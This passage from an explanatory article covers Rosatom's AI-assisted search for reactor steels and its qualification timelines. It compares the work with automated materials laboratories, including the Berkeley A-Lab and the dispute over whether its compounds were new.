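where T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time to failure in hours. For a given stress, tests with the same P should be equivalent. Sixty years at 550 °C has the same P as about two years at 600 °C. This works only if the steel fails in the same way at both temperatures. A harmful phase might form slowly at 550 °C but not at 600 °C, in which case the hotter test would miss it.

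Modelling can help researchers choose test conditions and explain the results, and it can show which alloys are too similar to be worth testing separately. But it can't yet replace the final irradiation, since researchers need reactor data to check the models. Dub said in October 2024 that Rosatom still had to refine its accelerated test methods and get national standards for them approved, according to Медиацентр атомной промышленности's *«Росатом» представил на XXII Менделеевском съезде по общей и прикладной химии* (2024). Until the regulator accepts a faster method, that method mostly saves time before qualification.

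### The TsNIITMASH steel for BR-1200

A new steel can be far from use when its developer announces it, as a more conventional project illustrates. In February, www1.ru (2026) reported that TsNIITMASH had created its heat-resistant steel for BR-1200. The steel is for equipment in the primary circuit, which contains the hot lead, so it must resist radiation and corrosion at 500–600 °C.

TsNIITMASH chose an austenitic steel, whose atoms are arranged in the same pattern as those in a stainless steel sink. Such steels are strong at high temperatures, but according to a research report from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, they tend to swell under irradiation. Swelling is a greater problem for cladding than for equipment further from the fuel.

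The project is conventional even though the institute used computer modelling. The institute's metallurgists started from long experience with liquid-metal reactors and a well-understood type of steel, and improved on the long-term strength of EP302, a steel of that type.

TsNIITMASH has also tested laser welding, both for joining the new steel to itself and for joining austenitic steel to steel with 9–12% chromium. World Nuclear News' *New heat-resistant steel developed for BR-1200* reports that laser welding was much more productive than arc welding and kept the quality high. Mixed joints matter because the two steels expand by different amounts when heated, which puts stress on the weld.

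The steel therefore seems to have passed through composition design and at least some laboratory and welding tests. Rosatom has not announced the steel's composition, how long the creep tests lasted or what radiation dose the steel has received. It also has not announced full-size production or approval for use in a reactor.

Rosatom plans to start the first BR-1200 in 2036 and the second in 2038. If construction takes six years, factories will need to begin making large parts by about 2030. A creep test as long as the longest on EP302M-Sh would finish just in time if it began when Rosatom announced the steel. The schedule is possible, especially if the institute had already done a lot of testing, but it leaves little time to change the composition after a bad result.

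### Which steels does BREST-OD-300 use?

Rosatom originally hoped to start BREST-OD-300 in 2026. In July 2026 a manager at the site said that the vessel and its metal cavities were in place (Кашеварова, 2026, *В Северске рассказали, как идет строительство реактора БРЕСТ-ОД-300*). On 17 November Rosatom announced that workers had begun assembling the 160-tonne basket that will hold the fuel and direct the flow of lead, according to RIA Novosti. Russia now plans to start the whole complex in 2030, including the plants that make and reprocess its fuel.

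Engineers chose the main steels long before Rosatom's AI search. *Study of construction materials for a lead-cooled reactor* names two steels for the main equipment and a steel with about 12% chromium for the cladding.

| Part | Steel | Main additions to the iron |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | EP823 | 10–12% chromium, 1.0–1.3% silicon, 0.5–0.8% nickel |
| Main equipment | 10Х15Н9С3Б1 (EP302) | About 15% chromium, 9% nickel, 3% silicon, 1% niobium |
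| Main equipment | 10Х9НСМФБ | About 9% chromium, with small amounts of nickel, silicon, molybdenum, vanadium and niobium |
| Steam generator tubes | EP302M | Chromium and nickel, with silicon, molybdenum and nitrogen |

The most plausible use for a new alloy in this reactor is as cladding on later batches of fuel. The core has 169 fuel assemblies, and at the higher planned burn-up (the share of the fuel that has undergone fission), operators would replace about 35 of them a year. They could introduce a few assemblies with new cladding and examine them before changing the rest. World Nuclear News says that the focus will be on the unit's performance for about its first 10 years and that it will become commercial later, which would suit this kind of trial.

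The AI-selected alloy would compete with two projects that seem to be ahead of it, because Rosatom has described only a laboratory check of the alloy. VNIINM has made a pilot batch of two-layer tubes with a 0.3 mm protective layer of steel, according to Rosatom Newsletter's *Lead-Cooled Reactor Made Tangible*. Dub said in October 2024 that Rosatom was setting up production of up to 1,000 metres of tube a year from steel strengthened with tiny oxide particles.

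A new alloy could also be used in replacement parts, such as a pump impeller, which might be easier to change than a piece of the vessel. The impeller's steel would still need tests in flowing lead and approval for that use.

Among future reactors, VVER-SKD is the furthest from deployment. The steel for its vessel is an improved version of a grade that Russia already uses. Dub said in August 2026 that all the necessary laboratory and pilot tests were complete and that the steel's yield strength exceeded 650 MPa at 400 °C. Engineers still have to develop methods for making parts of the vessel and estimating its life, then set up production and qualify the product. Rosatom expects to build the reactor in series only after 2040, so even a steel that has finished its main tests can be well over a decade from routine use.

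By early 2021, Rosatom had chosen the main material for the internals of VVER-SKD, and that material was already undergoing reactor tests. The AI-selected alloy could be an alternative to it or meant for a different part, such as cladding.

### How much time does a faster search save?

Suppose that a conventional search takes three years and an AI search takes six weeks, or about 0.1 years. Assume that the later work consists of

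- two years of laboratory tests
- six years of irradiation
- two years of examination
- two years to enter the design codes.

Creep tests take five years and manufacturing trials take four, but both can run during the eight years of irradiation and examination. The work after the search therefore takes 12 years. The length of the whole project falls from 15 years to 12.1, or by 19%.

The share saved is

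(S − s)/(S + R),

where S is the length of the old search, s is the length of the new one, and R is the time that the remaining work takes. The result changes with the assumptions.

| Old search (years) | Remaining work (years) | Old total (years) | New total (years) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 12.1 | 14% |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 12.1 | 19% |
| 5 | 12 | 17 | 12.1 | 29% |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 20.1 | 13% |

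The lower figures may fit Rosatom better, because its searches were already fairly quick. Dub and Rudskoy reported that Rosatom had assessed more than 550,000 alloy variants by computer, over twice as many as in the later AI search. They also said that choosing the main material for the internals of VVER-SKD had taken only two years, including accelerated tests for swelling and cracking, so the search for a composition must have taken less time.

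An alloy chosen in the summer of 2025 that needed 12 more years of work would be ready in about 2037. That is too late for the first BR-1200 if Rosatom keeps to its schedule, but early enough for VVER-SKD and for later cores of BREST-OD-300.

Cutting the irradiation from six years to three would save about as much time as the AI search does. The creep tests would then be the slowest part of the work, so cutting the irradiation further would help only if they became shorter too.

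Choosing alloys more accurately could save more time than choosing them faster. Under the same assumptions, an alloy that fails its final examination has taken 10 years to test. If half of the chosen alloys pass, a laboratory that tests them one after another will need two attempts on average, or 20 years. If better predictions raise the pass rate to two-thirds, the average falls to 1.5 attempts, or 15 years. The real saving would be smaller, because laboratories usually irradiate several candidates together and drop many of the bad ones early.

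## How do Rosatom's results compare with those of other automated laboratories?

Several automated laboratories have published how many samples they made, what they measured and what they counted as a success. Rosatom has published none of this for its 2025 samples, so nobody can rank its materials against theirs. The other laboratories' results still give an idea of what such equipment can achieve, and one laboratory's work shows how easily a claim to have made "new materials" can be mistaken.

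### The A-Lab's first 17 days

That laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) describes how it made inorganic powders, mainly oxides and phosphates. These are closer to ceramics than to steel.

The team began with compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. It took them from the Materials Project, a public database, and checked them against similar calculations by Google DeepMind. For each target, models trained on published experiments generated up to five recipes and a furnace temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the starting powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Software then estimated which compounds the product contained. If the target made up less than half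 of the product, an active-learning program searched for a better recipe.

One target was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The ingredients tended to form two intermediate compounds that did not readily react further. The program found a route through a different intermediate, from which the final reaction released almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70%.

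The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. The team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. It later corrected this to 36 of 57, or 63%. Only 30% of the recipes worked, so the laboratory did well partly because it tried about six recipes per target.

The closed loop's active learning found only six of the 36 compounds. The other 30 came from recipes that the models had proposed by analogy with published ones, so a laboratory with the same robots and no feedback could have made most of the compounds. Rosatom's 2025 samples could therefore be good work even if, as seems likely, they did not come from a closed loop.

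### Were the compounds new?

Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley researchers had made by regrinding and reheating samples by hand, and concluded that none was new.

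The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes. The other seven were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product by weight. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the corrected total.) The critics found at least one of four problems in 35 of the full successes:

- In 18 cases, the proposed structure matched the X-ray data very poorly.
- In 8 cases, the team had matched the data to a different structure from the one it had predicted.
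- In 24 cases, nothing showed that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order, and a known compound had the same atoms in a disordered arrangement.
- In 3 cases, other researchers had already reported the compound.

The third problem is the most important for understanding the word "new", and Mg₃NiO₄ is a good example. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure, and chemists have long known that they mix in any proportion, with magnesium and nickel atoms scattered at random over the same sites. The Materials Project predicted a compound in which each metal has its own sites. That would be a new crystal, but it should produce extra X-ray peaks, and these were missing from the X-ray pattern of the A-Lab's sample.

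A short calculation supports the simpler explanation. In a random mixture, the size of the crystal's repeating unit changes almost in proportion to the composition. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The A-Lab's sample measured 4.2031. The share of nickel among the metal atoms is therefore about

(4.214 − 4.2031)/(4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.26,

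or roughly one atom in four. This is what anyone would get by mixing the ingredients for Mg₃NiO₄ without producing any special order. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the ordered compound might exist but thought that making it would require a different method.

Some of the other cases were harder to settle with X-rays, including a target that contained tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons to antimony's 51, so swapping the two barely changes the diffraction pattern. The critics found that a known disordered compound plus some tin oxide explained the data.

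### Reading X-ray data automatically

The A-Lab's software identified powders using Rietveld refinement. In this method, a program calculates the X-ray pattern that a proposed mixture of crystals would produce, then adjusts details such as the amount of each crystal until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The program can only compare structures it has been given, so if the list includes the hoped-for compound but not a related disordered compound, it may report a reasonable match to the wrong material.

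A less symmetrical structure also has more quantities to adjust, so it is easier to fit to almost any data. Leeman and colleagues recommend trying known compounds first, including leftover ingredients, and accepting a new structure only if it explains the data better. They concluded that automatic refinement was not yet reliable enough to identify new materials by itself. Palgrave was blunter, telling Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab's refinements were at a "completely novice human level".

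Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team with Yan Zeng, had already replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. He published extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of robotics, but a weaker one of the claim to have discovered 41 materials, which depended on identifying them correctly.

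*Nature* later published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, while four remained inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

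The two sides still count successes differently. The corrected paper counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success, while the critics would often call the same powder a known material. Both can be right about what the powder contained. The sensible conclusion is that the A-Lab's robots usually made something very close to the target, but the experiment did not show that they had discovered dozens of materials.

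### What counts as a new alloy?

The word "new" is even less informative for metals. Most of the atoms in a steel are distributed at random over the same set of crystal sites, so raising the chromium content from 12% to 12.5% changes the composition but barely changes the X-ray pattern. A metallurgist could call the result a new alloy, a new grade or a slightly different batch of an old alloy.

If Rosatom's line varied chromium in steps of half a percentage point, it could produce its ten "unique" compositions a day within a single familiar family of steels. That could be what a reactor designer needs, because small changes in a well-understood steel are easier to qualify, but it would be a different achievement from finding a new family. Leeman and colleagues suggest that anyone who claims a new material should explain how it relates to known ones and what distinguishes it. For an alloy,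 that would mean naming the closest existing grade.

Alloy researchers can avoid much of the argument over whether a material is new by reporting its properties, because a steel that lasts twice as long under load at 650 °C is useful even if it isn't new.

### Battery materials at Berkeley

The Berkeley group's more recent work includes a measured property in its definition of success. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the A-Lab inside a sealed box of nitrogen. It makes compounds of lithium, other metals and chlorine that let lithium ions move through them and could be useful in solid-state batteries. Many such compounds react with traces of water in the air.

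Two robot arms handle the weighing, mixing, heating and grinding. People still do some of the measurement work, such as sealing each sample under plastic film before it leaves the box for X-ray diffraction. The researchers say they could have automated everything but chose not to because of cost, reliability and flexibility. The original A-Lab requires less human work at this stage. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026), on another battery material, describes a robot arm that prepares each powder, loads it into the X-ray instrument and takes it out again.

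OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the experiments in the sealed laboratory, using two sets of instructions. The first was to look for surprising results, propose an explanation and design a test. The second was to look for patterns across many samples and apply them to untried compositions. After the 289th sample, a separate statistical model started suggesting 40 candidates at a time for GPT-5 to choose from.

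The laboratory made and measured 352 samples. A sample counted as a success if it contained a high proportion of the intended crystal structure and its lithium-ion conductivity exceeded a set threshold. The success rate rose from 1.33% in the first 75 samples that the AI proposed to 5.33% in the last 75.

That is an increase from one success to four. If five successes were distributed at random between two batches of 75, the later batch would get at least four of them about 18% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but this comparison alone is weak evidence for it. The first A-Lab was trying to make particular compounds, while the second was searching for an uncommon combination of properties, so comparing 63% with 5% makes little sense, and the low rate isn't a sign that the robots worked badly.

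Heating was the slowest step. Each furnace run took an average of 21 hours, and each of the two furnaces could hold six samples that needed the same temperature programme. Even with full furnaces, the laboratory could heat only about 14 samples a day, so 352 samples would have needed about 26 days. Rosatom's goal of ten compositions a day is similar to that maximum, so it is plausible for this kind of equipment, although making metal is a different process.

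### Structural alloys in Texas

The recent results most relevant to Rosatom's come from Texas A&M University, where researchers looked for strong alloys that also stretch a long way before breaking. *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discoVery and Exploration)* reports 48 alloys that they made and tested in three rounds. The alloys combined up to eight metals, including iron, chromium, nickel and vanadium.

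The researchers ran CALPHAD calculations on about 1.5 million compositions, roughly six times as many as in Rosatom's search, and kept about 27,000 that should form a single phase. They chose the first 16 alloys to be as varied as possible. A model then used measurements from earlier rounds to choose each new batch.

The physical work seems to have been fairly traditional. The researchers melted ingots of about 35 grams in an arc furnace, turned each one over and remelted it 10 times, and then heated it for 24 hours. If an ingot lost more than 0.5% of its mass, they processed it again. The loop was closed in the sense that results guided later choices, but the laboratory still needed people to run it.

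They measured the alloys' yield strength, breaking strength, stretch and hardness, and used some of the results to simulate how far a projectile would penetrate. The strongest alloys had a breaking strength of up to about 1,480 MPa, nearly three times the minimum for common stainless steel, and stretched by about 50%. However, at least 36% of their atoms were nickel, which would tend to dissolve in the molten lead of BREST-OD-300.

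The researchers counted an alloy as a failure if it formed a second phase, however strong it was. Vanadium made the alloys stronger but made the brittle sigma phase more likely to form. The three strongest alloys contained 24% vanadium, as did three failed alloys.

They dealt with this by lowering the scores of risky alloys instead of rejecting them outright, so the model could still choose one that promised a large enough improvement. The researchers say a strict filter would have missed the whole region where their strongest alloys were.

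Rosatom has not said how strictly its search rejected alloys. If it discarded every composition that the software rated as likely to form a harmful phase, it may have lost some of the best ones. That might still be the right choice for a reactor, because years of heat and radiation can cause such a phase to form in a borderline steel.

### One film, 18 experiments

A Japanese team used language models to study how to make a single material, lithium cobalt oxide, which is common in batteries. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) connected the models to an automated system that deposits thin films of the material. The AI ran 18 experiments and wrote notes on how the process works as it went.

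The system tested conditions that it predicted would fail as well as ones that it predicted would work. Testing the predicted failures is useful because good films made above a predicted crystallisation threshold don't show what happens below it. In its tests, the films started to crystallise abruptly at a threshold temperature and grew best between 650 and 690 °C.

The team aimed for highly crystalline films and a better explanation of how they form, so it has no success rate to compare with Berkeley's. Its work also shows that 18 samples can be 18 attempts at the same composition, and some of Rosatom's samples could be repeat attempts too.

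### Laboratories that are still being built

Rosatom's pilot complex is one of several installations that were announced before they had produced results. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said it would establish its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, focused on materials science. The plan was part of a partnership with the British government that also covered clean energy and AI safety research (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced the laboratory's opening by early December 2026.

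Google DeepMind's GNoME project has already predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals that the company's British laboratory could test. At the first A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 1,800 years to attempt them all, so the British laboratory will have to be very selective.

Two American projects have aims closer to Rosatom's. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bringing the AlloyBot Self-Driving Laboratory to Life* (2026) describes a plan to develop tungsten alloys for fusion reactors 100 times faster. AlloyBot has made samples of other alloys, but the hundredfold speedup is still a goal.

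The other project is at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In *Searching for superior materials* (Laird, 2024), the materials scientist Saryu Fensin described a system in which a robot arm loads thimble-sized pieces of alloy into a machine that measures their strength. She said her team's biggest problem was a shortage of data, and that the team might eventually make and test hundreds of thousands of combinations. She wants to cut the time per alloy from hours to minutes.

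Texas A&M also plans to use robots for more of its physical work. Its new facility has a six-year grant of $24.9 million and should process 50 alloys a month in its first year and later more than 200, according to the Waco Tribune-Herald. Rosatom's target of ten a day would be about 300 a month, but it seems to cover only making the alloys, and a laboratory that also cuts, polishes and pulls apart every sample will be slower.

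### Automating only the simulation

Some AI systems reported as discovering materials don't make anything. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago announced a group of AI agents that carry out a complex type of simulation from start to finish. Argonne's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) presents them as a way to open the method to more scientists. The agents set up and run the calculations for researchers, but someone else has to find out whether the predicted material can be made.

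A Chinese project predicted far more materials than it made. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University and Alibaba's research institute built an AI agent called ElementsClaw to look for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. It screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of processor time and predicted 68,000 possible superconductors, according to 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*. The researchers made four of these and confirmed that all four were superconductors. The best of them superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin, or about −267 °C.

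The four confirmed materials are stronger evidence than the other 68,000 predictions, though the researchers presumably chose candidates that looked promising and practical to make. Rosatom's search through 250,000 alloys is similar to ElementsClaw's, since in both cases software did the searching and a laboratory checked the result. The samples in the annual report belong with the work at Berkeley and Texas because machines made them.

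### Rosatom beside the others

The table compares Rosatom's 2025 samples with four of these projects and the University of Toronto's search for printable alloys. Only the Toronto project compared its results with a commercial alloy, Inconel 625. The others used predictions, random choice or their own earlier samples as baselines. Those baselines are reasonable for judging a search method, but not for judging a steel meant for reactors.

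Rosatom's row is mostly empty partly because Rosatom is a company. University researchers have to publish their data to get a paper accepted, but a company may prefer to keep a promising composition secret until it has a patent, so the blanks are not evidence of poor results.

The table does not include resistance to radiation. Rosatom has an unusual advantage in testing this property because it runs a fast reactor and has already used an ion accelerator to test steels. If it connected those facilities to automated synthesis, it could collect data that very few other laboratories could match.

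| Laboratory | Samples made | Compositions published | Properties measured | Baseline used | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "AI-driven automated synthesis"; details not stated |
| A-Lab, 2023 (Szymanski and colleagues) | 353 recipes for 57 targets | Yes | Phases present | Predicted crystal structures | Recipe choice, synthesis and X-ray analysis |
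| Sealed A-Lab, 2026 (Fei and colleagues) | 352 | Lithium chlorides with 19 other metals | Phases and ionic conductivity | First 75 AI-proposed samples | Recipe choice and synthesis; people help with measurements |
| Texas A&M, 2026 | 48 alloys | Ranges for the strongest alloys | Strength, stretch and hardness | Random choice from the screened alloys | Mainly the choice of alloys |
| Japanese thin films, 2026 (Takahara and colleagues) | 18 experiments | One compound, lithium cobalt oxide | Crystal quality | The AI's own predictions | Choice of conditions and operation of the equipment |
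| Toronto, 2026 (Gaulin) | At least six new alloys | Yes, for the two best | Hardness and oxidation | Inconel 625 | Choice of alloys, printing and some testing |
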